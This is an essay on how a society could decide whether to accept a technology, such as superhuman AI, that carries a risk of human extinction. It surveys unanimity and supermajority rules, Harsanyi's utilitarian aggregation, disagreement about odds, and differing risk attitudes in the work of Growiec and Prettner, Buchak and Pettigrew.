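A doctor needs a patient's consent to try a dangerous drug on her, even if the trial would help thousands of others. If the patient can veto a risk to her life, it seems a farmer in Kenya should be able to veto an AI that might kill him.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give a similar argument in *The Rule of Unanimity*. Someone with a veto will agree to a decision only if she expects it to leave her no worse off, perhaps because others compensate her. If everyone has a veto, nobody can impose a loss on anyone else. They weigh this benefit against the time and effort of reaching agreement, which grow with the number of people who must agree.

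People might also choose unanimity as insurance, as Parisi and Klick (2001) argue in *The Disunity of Unanimity*. Suppose three people have $3 to divide. Under majority rule, two of them can take $1.50 each and leave the third with nothing. Under unanimity, they would presumably take $1 each. Someone who didn't know whether she would be in the majority could expect $1 on average either way, so if she dislikes risk she should prefer unanimity. In this example the $3 is still there however long they argue, but if an asteroid is on its way, all three could lose everything by failing to agree.

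Unanimous agreement among 8.3 billion people is almost impossible. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree is about one in 4,000. In practice far more people would refuse, some because they wanted payment for their consent. A veto also does little to include people in the decision, because it lets the farmer reject a finished proposal but gives him no part in designing a better one.

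A right to refuse every risk would also rule out ordinary activities such as driving, which puts other people in slight danger. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies. The right might apply only to risks above some threshold, or people might be allowed to override it if they pay compensation.

Neither individual risk thresholds nor compensation works well for extinction. A threshold for each person's risk could permit a tiny risk of killing everyone, and nobody could collect compensation afterwards. Developers could pay people in advance, but a person who refused the money would face the same danger as one who took it.

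Drivers can also say that they accept similar risks from one another and that nearly everyone benefits from being able to drive. This justifies ordinary risks better than either a threshold or a payment does. It would justify a dangerous AI project only if the people in danger had a fair share of its benefits, and the farmer might have almost none.

The most serious objection to a universal veto is that it also lets people block protective measures. Suppose a mission could deflect an asteroid but had a small chance of sending a fragment into an inhabited region. People in that region could veto the mission, leaving everyone else exposed to the asteroid without their consent. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, concludes that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. When people want incompatible things, some of them must live with a result they didn't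 agree to, even when that result is that nothing changes.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Supermajority rules usually favour one option, which wins unless the other gets enough votes. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that such a bias isn't necessarily wrong but needs a justification. A common one is that change is risky and the present situation is familiar. This argument is weak when the present situation is itself dangerous, for example when an asteroid is approaching.

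A supermajority rule favours the status quo, so the result can depend on how people describe the status quo. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want a moratorium on building superhuman AI, and any change needs 75 per cent. If the status quo is a law that lets companies build what they like, the moratorium fails. If the status quo is a world without superhuman AI, building it is the change that needs 75 per cent, and it fails.

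Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, point out that a supermajority rule can treat both sides equally by requiring 75 per cent for either side to win. But such a rule often produces no verdict, and they suggest that judges could sometimes decide in those cases. A 60–40 vote on AI would settle nothing, and companies could presumably keep building it while the judges considered the question.

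Weitzman's rule is more useful here because it makes increases in cooling hard to approve and decreases easy, whatever the current level. But it assumes that less cooling is always safer. If the world had been spraying particles for 50 years, suddenly stopping could warm it very quickly, yet under his three-quarters rule a quarter of the votes would be enough to stop. Weitzman allows that too little cooling could be the worse mistake in some scenarios, and an assembly would then need a different threshold for ending the programme than for starting it.

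By the same reasoning, a group deciding whether to act should do so if more than a share φ of its members want to. If wrongly going ahead with a technology is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly doing without it, φ is about 0.999, so the group needs almost unanimous support. For an asteroid, failing to deflect it might be 1,000 times as bad as launching an unnecessary mission. Then φ is about 0.001, and support from about one person in a thousand should be enough to launch the mission. Requiring unanimity and letting any one person act are therefore the two extremes of the same rule, and each makes sense when one mistake is vastly worse than the other.

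People who disagree about a technology usually disagree about which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks superhuman AI will probably kill everyone would set φ close to 1, while someone who thinks it is humanity's best protection against other dangers might set it close to 0. Arguing about the voting rule would then largely repeat the argument about whether to build the AI.

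## Adding up individual evaluations of a gamble

A society could add up everyone's utilities instead of counting votes, much as Weitzman added up losses to find the best level of cooling. The main argument for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rank his work among the most important in twentieth-century ethics.

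### From unanimity to a sum

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If at least one person prefers a gamble and nobody prefers the alternative, society prefers it too.

It follows that society's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the utilities of its n members:

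W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the first person's utility and a₁ is the positive weight that society gives it.

Addition doesn't appear in any of the premises, so it isn't obvious where the sum comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the main step with gifts of fruit, but it works equally well with lives. Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their own survival, and what happens to them depends on a fair coin toss.

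| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Both live | Both die |
| Option B | Only Ann lives | Only Bob lives |

Ann has a 50 per cent chance of living under either option, so she is indifferent between them. So is Bob, and society must therefore be indifferent too. If we set W at 0 when both die, this means:

½W(both live) + ½ × 0 = ½W(only Ann lives) + ½W(only Bob lives)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of saving both people equals the value of saving Ann plus the value of saving Bob. The same reasoning applies to other outcomes and larger groups.

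Adding up utilities can give a different result from voting. Suppose Maria, Tom and Ines agree that the new technology carries an 8 per cent risk of extinction, which gives it an expected utility of 92. Maria and Tom, who rate the present world at 90, would each gain 2 and vote yes. Ines, who rates it at 98, would lose 6 and vote no. The technology would win the vote by two to one, but total expected utility would fall by 2. If each person's utility has equal weight, going ahead raises the total only if the risk is below about 7.3 per cent.

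### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that the weights should be equal. Utility scales have no natural unit, so if we multiplied all of Ines's utilities by ten, they would still describe the same preferences. But in an unweighted sum, her loss would then be far larger than Maria's and Tom's gains together. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we decide how to compare different people's scales.

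One solution that sounds fair is relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best outcome a utility of 1. This rescaling can change the answer considerably. In the earlier example, an AI will either kill everyone or give each person 10 more years. Without it, the 20-year-old can expect another 60 years and the 80-year-old another 8. Suppose both women judge gambles by how many years they can expect to live. If every year counts equally, the total is higher with the AI as long as the risk of death is below about 23 per cent. If each woman's scale runs from 0 to 1, the limit rises to about 35 per cent, because each of the older woman's years then counts nearly four times as much as each of the younger woman's. Both methods are consistent with the theorem.

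Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who must choose for society without knowing which member she will turn out to be. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the n members, and maximises expected utility, she will give each person's utility a weight of 1/n. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that she has to compare being Maria, with Maria's preferences, to being Ines, with Ines's preferences. The observer may be able to imagine some of what Cleopatra or Shakespeare wanted, but presumably not all of it. And if she sets aside every preference of her own, it is unclear who is making the comparison.

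Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being, because they describe how people choose between gambles. Ines might rate the present world at 98 because she loves it, or because she hates taking risks. If her rating reflects caution, adding it to Maria's 90 doesn't give the total of their well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi by starting with someone who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being. If that ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, his sum is a weighted version of the original total. This is a good answer for people who already think society should maximise total well-being, but it gives other people little reason to adopt that view.

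### Dying together or one at a time

Many people would prefer one of Ann and Bob's two options to the other, even though both options give each person a 50 per cent risk of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. Option A treats Ann and Bob alike whatever happens, while option B guarantees that one of them survives.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem about fairness in 1967. One person dies whether a coin decides who it is (option B) or Bob is chosen outright, so with equal weights the sum is the same. Diamond thought that tossing the coin was better because it gives both people a chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* describes a similar case, in which a parent has something two children can't share and would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to one of them. Preferring the coin toss conflicts with Harsanyi's second premise, because if Ann's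 death and Bob's death are equally bad, a coin toss between them has the same expected utility as either.

The philosopher John Broome replies that having had a fair chance can be part of the outcome. Bob's death after a fair toss is then a different outcome from his death by someone's choice, and the conflict disappears. Another response is to drop Harsanyi's second premise and aim for equality in people's chances. Fleurbaey (2009) objects to this in *Assessing risky social situations*. Suppose a change in the climate will benefit either the tropics or the far north and harm the other, and either way inequality will be much worse than it is today. If nobody's expected utility falls, someone who looks only at people's chances must call the change harmless, although she knows she will think it harmful once it has happened.

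Equal chances can also make a catastrophe more likely, as Keeney (1980) showed. Suppose society judges a gamble only by the number of deaths, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be its utilities for no deaths, one death and two. If Bob is certain to die and Ann is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If each of them instead faces a separate 50 per cent risk, their chances are equal, but there is now a 25 per cent chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the equal chances must think that:

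¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

This simplifies to ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1), which means preferring an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference.

In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) distinguished a fair process from a fair distribution of deaths. Tossing a coin between Ann and Bob is a fair process with an unequal result. In *Equity in Social Risk*, Keller and Sarin (1988) found that people consider both the process and the distribution when they judge whether a policy is fair.

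Fleurbaey's own approach is "ex post", meaning that he starts from the possible final outcomes. For each outcome, he finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose living is worth 100 and dying 0, and someone who dislikes inequality thinks that 100 for one person and 0 for the other is only as good as 25 for each.

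| Gamble | Equally good level of welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both live or both die | 100 or 0, equally likely | 50 |
| Separate 50 per cent risks | 100, 25 or 0, with chances of ¼, ½ and ¼ | 37.5 |
| Exactly one dies | 25 for certain | 25 |

Under this method, a risk is more acceptable the more people share the same fate. Fleurbaey admits that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills either everyone or no one over one that threatens each person separately. But he thinks wanting to avoid catastrophes is attractive only when we worry that a disaster for one generation also endangers the next. His model rules out this danger by including everyone who will ever live and keeping their number fixed.

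That worry is justified for extinction. If we scale the example to 8.3 billion people, option A is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and option B is the certain death of half of humanity. Under option B, more than four billion people survive and can have children. A model with a fixed population cannot represent the difference this makes, so Fleurbaey's case for sharing the same fate is much weaker here than for Ann and Bob.

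Harsanyi's sum can also favour option B if people care about more than their own survival. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) recall an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Flying together leaves each person's risk unchanged and almost eliminates the risk of bereavement, so they should all take the same plane. People who want humanity to continue have a reason to do the opposite, to make sure that somebody survives. But this reason would no longer count if society followed Harsanyi's later proposal to leave out preferences about other people's lives.

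Surveys don't show a general wish to avoid catastrophes. An early test, *Equity and Public Risk*, found that most people preferred one certain death to separate risks for everyone. But of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, only three show an aversion to catastrophe, while 13 show the reverse and three are mixed. Answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a hypothetical disease threatened 600 people. When the researchers described the options by how many people would be saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain, but when they described them by how many would die, 78 per cent chose to gamble on saving everyone. Most of these studies concern fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence about how people would choose if humanity were at stake.

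### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and people rarely do when the danger is new. Suppose a northern and a southern country are considering a joint project to cool the planet. The project will shift the rains one way or the other, and nobody is sure which.

| | Rains move north | Rains move south |
|---|---|---|
| Northern country | +1 | −3 |
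| Southern country | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Each government is 90 per cent confident that the rains will move its way. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and both want the project. Yet their combined payoff is −2 wherever the rains go. As with the two men who both wanted a duel, no single forecast could justify both governments' support.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. His example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, modern one. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they love that way of life and expect the bridge to make it only a little more convenient. Mongin concludes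 that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

Spurious unanimity also makes it very hard to combine people's views. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and their utilities only from the members' utilities. They proved that if such a group respects all unanimous beliefs and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, it must take its probabilities from a single member.

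In 1995 Mongin proved a related theorem about groups whose members differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If the group also maximises expected utility and must follow every unanimous preference, it has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must satisfy a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some or all members are indifferent, no rule can meet these requirements. For example, a group that gives the two countries' utilities equal weight will reject the cooling project whatever forecast it uses, but unanimity requires it to accept. A group that copied the northern country's forecast and utilities would avoid the contradiction, because it would always share that country's preferences.

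People can also agree to reject a gamble for conflicting reasons, as Tom and Ines did when they voted against the new technology. Suppose Ines is right that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, not 20 per cent as Tom thinks. Going ahead would then raise Tom's expected utility by 5 and lower hers by 3, so their total would rise by 2. A society that trusted Ines's estimate and added up their utilities would take a risk of extinction that both of them had refused. Taking that risk is much harder to accept than turning down a bridge that everyone wants.

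### Restricting the Pareto principle

One solution is to respect unanimity only when people agree about the odds. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require society to be indifferent between two options if everyone is, but only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. They prove that a society meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. If the two countries' forecasts have equal weight, society assigns a 50 per cent chance to the rains moving in each direction. Each country's expected loss is then 1, so society rejects the project.

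Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worry that a president might use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore everyone outside the majority. Their result removes this excuse, but it doesn't determine the weights. A society could meet their condition and still give all the weight to one person's beliefs. It could also rely on Ines's estimate of the risk and take the gamble that she and Tom both refuse, because the condition doesn't require society to follow a shared refusal when the two disagree about the odds.

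A later paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), proposes respecting a unanimous preference if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. No single forecast could justify the cooling project for both governments, so their agreement doesn't count. Tom and Ines's agreement to refuse the new technology does count, because a 20 per cent risk would give them both good reason to refuse it. That seems the better result when the gamble could end in extinction.

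Even agreement about the odds can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses a problem called "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each knows something the others don't. Mongin illustrated it with balls drawn from an urn. Another example is a laboratory where a disaster will happen if and only if two separate safety systems have both failed, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failure. Two inspectors each check a different system and find that it has failed. Not knowing what the other found, each reports a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The average of their estimates is 1 per cent, but the true risk is 100 per cent. They would have discovered this if they had shared their evidence as well as their estimates.

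People can be unsure of their preferences as well as of the facts. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) represents such a person with several utility functions instead of one. She prefers a gamble only if it ranks higher on all of them, and otherwise reserves judgement. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply if some people prefer one option and the rest are undecided. For these cases, Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that if nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, society shouldn't think so either.

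For example, suppose the risk of extinction is 7 per cent, so the technology has an expected utility of 93. Maria rates the present world at 90 and wants to go ahead. Ines is now unsure whether to rate the present world at 92 or 98, so she reserves judgement. Neither woman thinks keeping the present world is at least as good as going ahead, so society shouldn't conclude that it is.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that, under this principle, society must consider every combination of people's possible utilities. With equal weights, the technology's total is 186, while the present world's is 182 if Ines settles on 92 and 188 if she settles on 98. The technology ranks higher in the first case and lower in the second, so society must reserve judgement too, although somebody still has to decide what happens in the meantime.

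Some people may never settle on a single number for how good a gamble is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single utility scale can't represent values that people are unable to trade off against one another. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that the people concerned have negotiated for each system's role, rather than humanity's combined preferences. That might work well for an AI assistant, but a decision about whether to risk extinction would still need one answer for everybody.

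### An equal say over the odds?

Equal voice is easier to justify for preferences than for estimates of risk. Ines isn't mistaken to value the present world at 98, and nobody knows better than she does how much it matters to her. But if the risk is really 5 per cent, Tom's estimate of 20 per cent is an error, and a decision based on it affects everyone. Giving his estimate equal weight might treat him with respect, but it could also make the decision worse for him.

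On the other hand, a say over values may give people little influence if they have no say over the odds. Tom and Ines had equal weight in the sum, but were overruled because society used only her estimate of the risk. If society had averaged their estimates as well as their utilities, it would have put the risk at 12.5 per cent and refused the gamble.

If everyone's utilities run from 0 for extinction to 100 for success, a society that averages people's probabilities and utilities can never overrule a unanimous vote on this technology. When each person expects less from the gamble than from the present world, the average expectation must also be lower. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem shows that no such guarantee can cover every possible choice, but it holds for this one. Giving experts' estimates more weight might make the decision more accurate, but it would remove this protection.

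Even if everyone's estimate counts equally, the estimates can be combined in more than one way. If people take an ordinary average of their estimates and then learn something new, they can get a different answer than if each had learned it before they averaged. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that, under mild conditions, a group that always responds rationally to new evidence must combine its members' probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them instead of adding them. The table applies three methods to the estimates of Maria (5 per cent), Tom (20 per cent) and Ines (5 per cent).

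| Method | Combined risk | Change in total utility from going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | −8 |
| Geometric average | 8.1% | −2.4 |
| Median | 5% | +7 |

All three methods treat the three people equally, but only the median favours going ahead. As with levels of cooling, an ordinary average rewards exaggeration. If Tom claimed to be certain of disaster, he would raise the average from 10 to 37 per cent. The median would stay at 5 per cent whether he was exaggerating or had good evidence. A geometric average is the most vulnerable to extreme answers, because one person who is certain that the technology is safe can bring the combined risk down to zero, and there would almost certainly be such a person among 8.3 billion.

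## When people differ in how much risk they accept

Maria and Ines agree about the odds but disagree about whether to take the gamble, perhaps because their risk attitudes differ. A person's risk attitude is how much weight they give to worse outcomes relative to better ones. If the worst outcome is extinction, an ordinary difference in risk attitude can lead one person to accept a 45 per cent risk of it and another to refuse a 1 per cent risk.

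### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to build AI that can do every kind of paid work better than people. Without it, consumption keeps growing at 1.75 per cent a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30 per cent a year, unless the AI has the wrong goals, in which case everyone dies immediately.

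The planner adds up humanity's utility over time, discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and counts extinction as 0. Let W₀ be the total without the AI and W₁ the total if the AI goes well. If the chance of extinction is p, building the AI has an expected value of (1 − p)W₁, so the planner should build it only if p is below:

1 − W₀/W₁

To work out the totals, Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the utility of consuming an amount C:

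u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

θ measures risk aversion, and most estimates based on people's behaviour are above 1. When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of C. The table shows how much the planner's answer depends on θ.

| θ | Utility from each doubling of consumption | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same every time | 45% |
| 1.5 | 29% less than from the doubling before | 0.28% |
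| 2 | Half as much as from the doubling before | 0.001% |

(One passage in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table of results and its later discussion both give 0.28.)

If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, utility has no upper limit, and enough growth can make up for a large chance of losing everything. If each doubling is worth less than the last by a fixed proportion, utility stays below a ceiling of 2 when θ is 1.5 and 1 when θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. At that level, someone with a θ of 1.5 already has 99.5 per cent of the utility that consumption could give her. Unlimited consumption could add only the remaining 0.5 per cent, which can't justify much risk of losing the rest.

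That starting point matters nearly as much as θ. It implies that someone who spends $47,000 a year would have to cut her spending to $1 a year before her life was no better than death. If people today consumed only 100 times the minimum, the same formulas would give a limit of about 6 per cent for a θ of 1.5. Poorer people would also accept more risk than richer people with the same θ, because they have more to gain. A farmer in Kenya living on a fiftieth of the average would have a limit of about 2 per cent if his own consumption also grew by 30 per cent a year.

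The discount rate also matters. With a θ of 1, the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI took over. With a θ of 1.5, extinction would have to come at least 196 years after. Anyone who finds the first result absurd has a reason to distrust the 45 per cent too, since both come from the same assumptions.

People who are willing to take a risk may still give up a great deal to remove it. The planner with a θ of 1 would also give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, which would bring it back to its starting level. A ballot that offered only "build it now" or "never build it" could therefore leave out the option that even the boldest voters would prefer,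 spending heavily to make the AI safe first.

Growiec and Prettner warn that θ may not describe how people feel about extinction at all. In their formula, θ also determines how willing people are to put off consumption, and nobody knows how closely that willingness matches their caution about existential risk. They also suggest that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than the death of everyone, because someone who dies can leave children behind.

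### Counting bold and cautious voters

Suppose everyone accepts the model's figures and votes on an AI with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Forty per cent of voters have a θ of 1, so they vote yes. The other 60 per cent have a θ of 1.5 and vote no, because the risk is about 18 times their limit. Voters therefore reject the AI by 60 to 40. If the proportions were reversed, they would approve it by 60 to 40, even if the risk were 40 per cent.

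A majority vote therefore does not reflect how far apart the two groups are. One might choose a midpoint between them instead, but the midpoint can be defined in more than one way.

| Way of combining the voters' attitudes | Highest acceptable risk | Decision on a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.28% | No |
| A planner with the voters' average θ, 1.3 | 2.4% | No |
| The average of the voters' own limits | 18% | Yes |

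Averaging everyone's risk limits gives the same answer as Harsanyi's sum of utilities if everyone's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a successful AI. On that scale, a gamble with a 5 per cent risk of extinction lowers a cautious voter's expected utility by at most 0.05 and raises each bold voter's by about 0.40. If just over a tenth of voters are bold, they can therefore commit everyone else to the gamble. Someone who wanted the AI built would have good reason to propose this method, which would sound fair.

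In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make these decisions. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to take more risk. Humanity could then act as if it were much less risk-averse than its average or median member. This is an impression, since nobody has measured these leaders' risk attitudes.

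### Separating caution from value

In Growiec and Prettner's formula, θ describes both how much people value extra consumption and how willing they are to gamble for it. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019). She argues that two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably make different choices.

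Consider a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one. Buchak starts with the utility of the worse outcome and adds a fraction, r(p), of the difference between the two:

worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

If r(p) is p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a smaller fraction, such as p², and a bold person uses a larger one, such as the square root of p. In Buchak's example, a student can go to law school, with a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1, or to music school, with a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in either case. Expected utility favours music, by 1 to 0.99. If the student squares the probabilities, law wins by 0.98 to 0.1.

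We can apply the same method to Maria's vote. Suppose her utilities of 100 for the new technology, 90 for the present world and 0 for extinction measure only how much she values each outcome, not her attitude to gambling. If she squares the 95 per cent chance of success, the technology's value falls from 95 to 90.25, which is still just above 90, so she votes yes. Ines might value all three outcomes exactly as Maria does but vote no because she is slightly more cautious. That caution could explain her earlier rating of 98.

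Buchak thinks a wide range of risk attitudes is reasonable. People want to make sure that things don't go too badly, but also want a chance of things going very well, and she sees no argument that shows how to balance these aims. But the range has limits, and it would be unreasonable for the student to choose law if she had a 98 per cent chance of succeeding in music. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

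Risk attitudes make the most difference when people gamble only once. Given a choice between $4 and a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing, a cautious person may well take the $4. If she faces the same choice a thousand times, she should toss the coin every time, because her average winnings per toss will almost certainly be close to $5. Humanity can't average out its losses this way if the first loss is extinction.

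### Being cautious for other people

Buchak argues that someone who chooses for another person should use that person's risk attitude if she knows it. If she doesn't, she should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. An earlier version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) recounts one of her examples. You are treating an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave him with some pain in either case. Buchak thinks you should use the ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

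She applies this principle to climate policy. People who will live in the next 200 years or so can't tell us their risk attitudes, so we should choose very cautiously for them, even if this costs us a great deal. Her rule is less extreme than a precautionary principle that considers only the worst case, because it also gives some weight to good outcomes and to the costs of preventing bad ones.

One function that fits Buchak's suggested limit is p^2.585, which gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of one sixth. Under it, the highest acceptable risk for the new technology falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the technology is worth about 88, less than the present world's 90. A government following this rule would refuse a gamble for future people that Maria would accept for herself.

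The philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees that cautious people's preferences deserve extra weight, but thinks Buchak's default goes too far. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022), he points out that it would forbid taking a risk for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance they would object. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

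Pettigrew's main example is a group of eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. If the leader goes on and slips, she will drag everyone down with her. She can't consult the others, but she knows that all eight value the summit equally, fear injury equally and agree on the odds. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the minority faces serious harm. Requiring a three-quarters majority to go on would lead to the same decision, without anyone having to measure the hikers' risk attitudes.

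### When extinction is the cautious choice

So far, caution has always been a reason to avoid extinction, because extinction was the worst outcome. But some people think a future of endless misery would be worse. Suppose such a future has a utility of −1, extinction 0 and a flourishing future +1, and that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of flourishing if it survives. The expected utility of survival is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so survival is better than extinction. A cautious person who squares the probability of the better outcome gets:

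−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

She should therefore prefer extinction. With this attitude, survival is worth the risk only if the chance of flourishing is above about 71 per cent. At Buchak's suggested limit of reasonable caution, that chance would have to be above about 76 per cent.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022; published in *The Monist* in 2024), Pettigrew develops this into an argument about longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that it is a good one. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that tries to secure a long, happy future and one that works towards painless human extinction. In his model, one unit of utility is a year of an extremely happy life. A billion years of happiness for 10 billion people is worth 10¹⁹ units, and a billion years of misery is worth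 −10¹⁹. He gives the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. A middling future, worth 10¹¹, is by far the most likely.

Pettigrew's earlier draft shows that the argument needs only a little caution. It uses the function p^1.5, under which a birdwatcher would trade an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none for a guaranteed 35. The table applies that function to the later paper's figures and shows, in trillions of units, how much each future adds to the value of survival.

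| Future | Expected utility | With mild caution |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +100 | +0.3 |
| Middling | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Long and miserable | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | +99 | −1.1 |

Extinction within a century has a value close to zero on this scale, while survival totals −1.1 trillion. A mildly cautious donor should therefore prefer extinction, even though the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But if the miserable future were only a quarter as likely as assumed, survival would be slightly better, and nobody can estimate a probability of 1 in 10 million that precisely.

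Pettigrew offers two reasons why a donor's moral choices should be cautious. The donor may be cautious herself, or morality may require her to use the combined risk attitudes of everyone the decision affects, with extra weight for the cautious, as in the case of the hikers. Most people are averse to risk, so on the second reason even a bold donor should choose cautiously.

He doesn't advocate extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that longtermists must be wrong about what makes a future valuable, or wrong to judge actions only by their outcomes, and he says he is agnostic about which conclusion to draw. In the earlier draft he added that his argument is so similar in form to the longtermists' that its existence casts doubt on theirs. That seems fair. Someone who finds his conclusion monstrous can hardly reject it just because the numbers are speculative, since the longtermists'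 numbers are speculative too.

### Three objections

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kacper Kowalczyk and Nikhil Venkatesh dispute each stage of Pettigrew's argument. They first ask why anyone should adopt other people's risk attitudes. If a risk attitude is only someone's personal view about how to pursue her goals, it isn't part of her interests, and people who want to benefit her have little reason to follow it.

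If a person's attitude to risk is part of her interests, a different problem arises. Two policies for Ann and Bob, who are equally cautious about risk, illustrate it.

| Chance | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ann gets a small benefit, Bob a large one | Ann gets a large benefit, Bob a small one |
| 1% | Ann gets a small benefit, Bob nothing | Ann gets nothing, Bob a small benefit |
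| 98% | Ann gets a small benefit, Bob nothing | Ann gets a small benefit, Bob nothing |

Ann and Bob can both reasonably prefer the first policy. Ann likes it because she is certain to get something. Bob will probably get nothing under either policy, so he would rather have a 1 per cent chance of a large benefit than a 2 per cent chance of a small one. Yet whatever happens, the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who receives them. An impartial official should be indifferent between them, and would find it hard to explain to a third person why she should pay anything for the first policy.

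Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that cautious people deserve extra weight. They suggest that the leader of the hikers should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. The need for consent would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk.

Their first objection is weaker when applied to public decisions than to private donors. They allow that elected representatives and legal proxies may have reason to follow other people's risk attitudes, and a government deciding whether to permit a dangerous AI claims to represent its citizens. If it ignored how much risk its citizens were willing to take, it would ignore much of what they disagree about.

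The second objection is a version of the non-identity problem, in which a decision affects who will exist. Decisions can also affect how cautious future people are. Suppose a woman can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in ten years, whose life is sure to be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have chosen otherwise, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's boldness favours the gamble.

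If we instead judge each option by the attitudes of the people it would produce, then parents should raise a child in a slightly worse place if growing up there would make the child bolder, because a bolder person would rate the same risky life more highly. The same reasoning would let a government justify risking extinction by first raising a generation to accept more risk.

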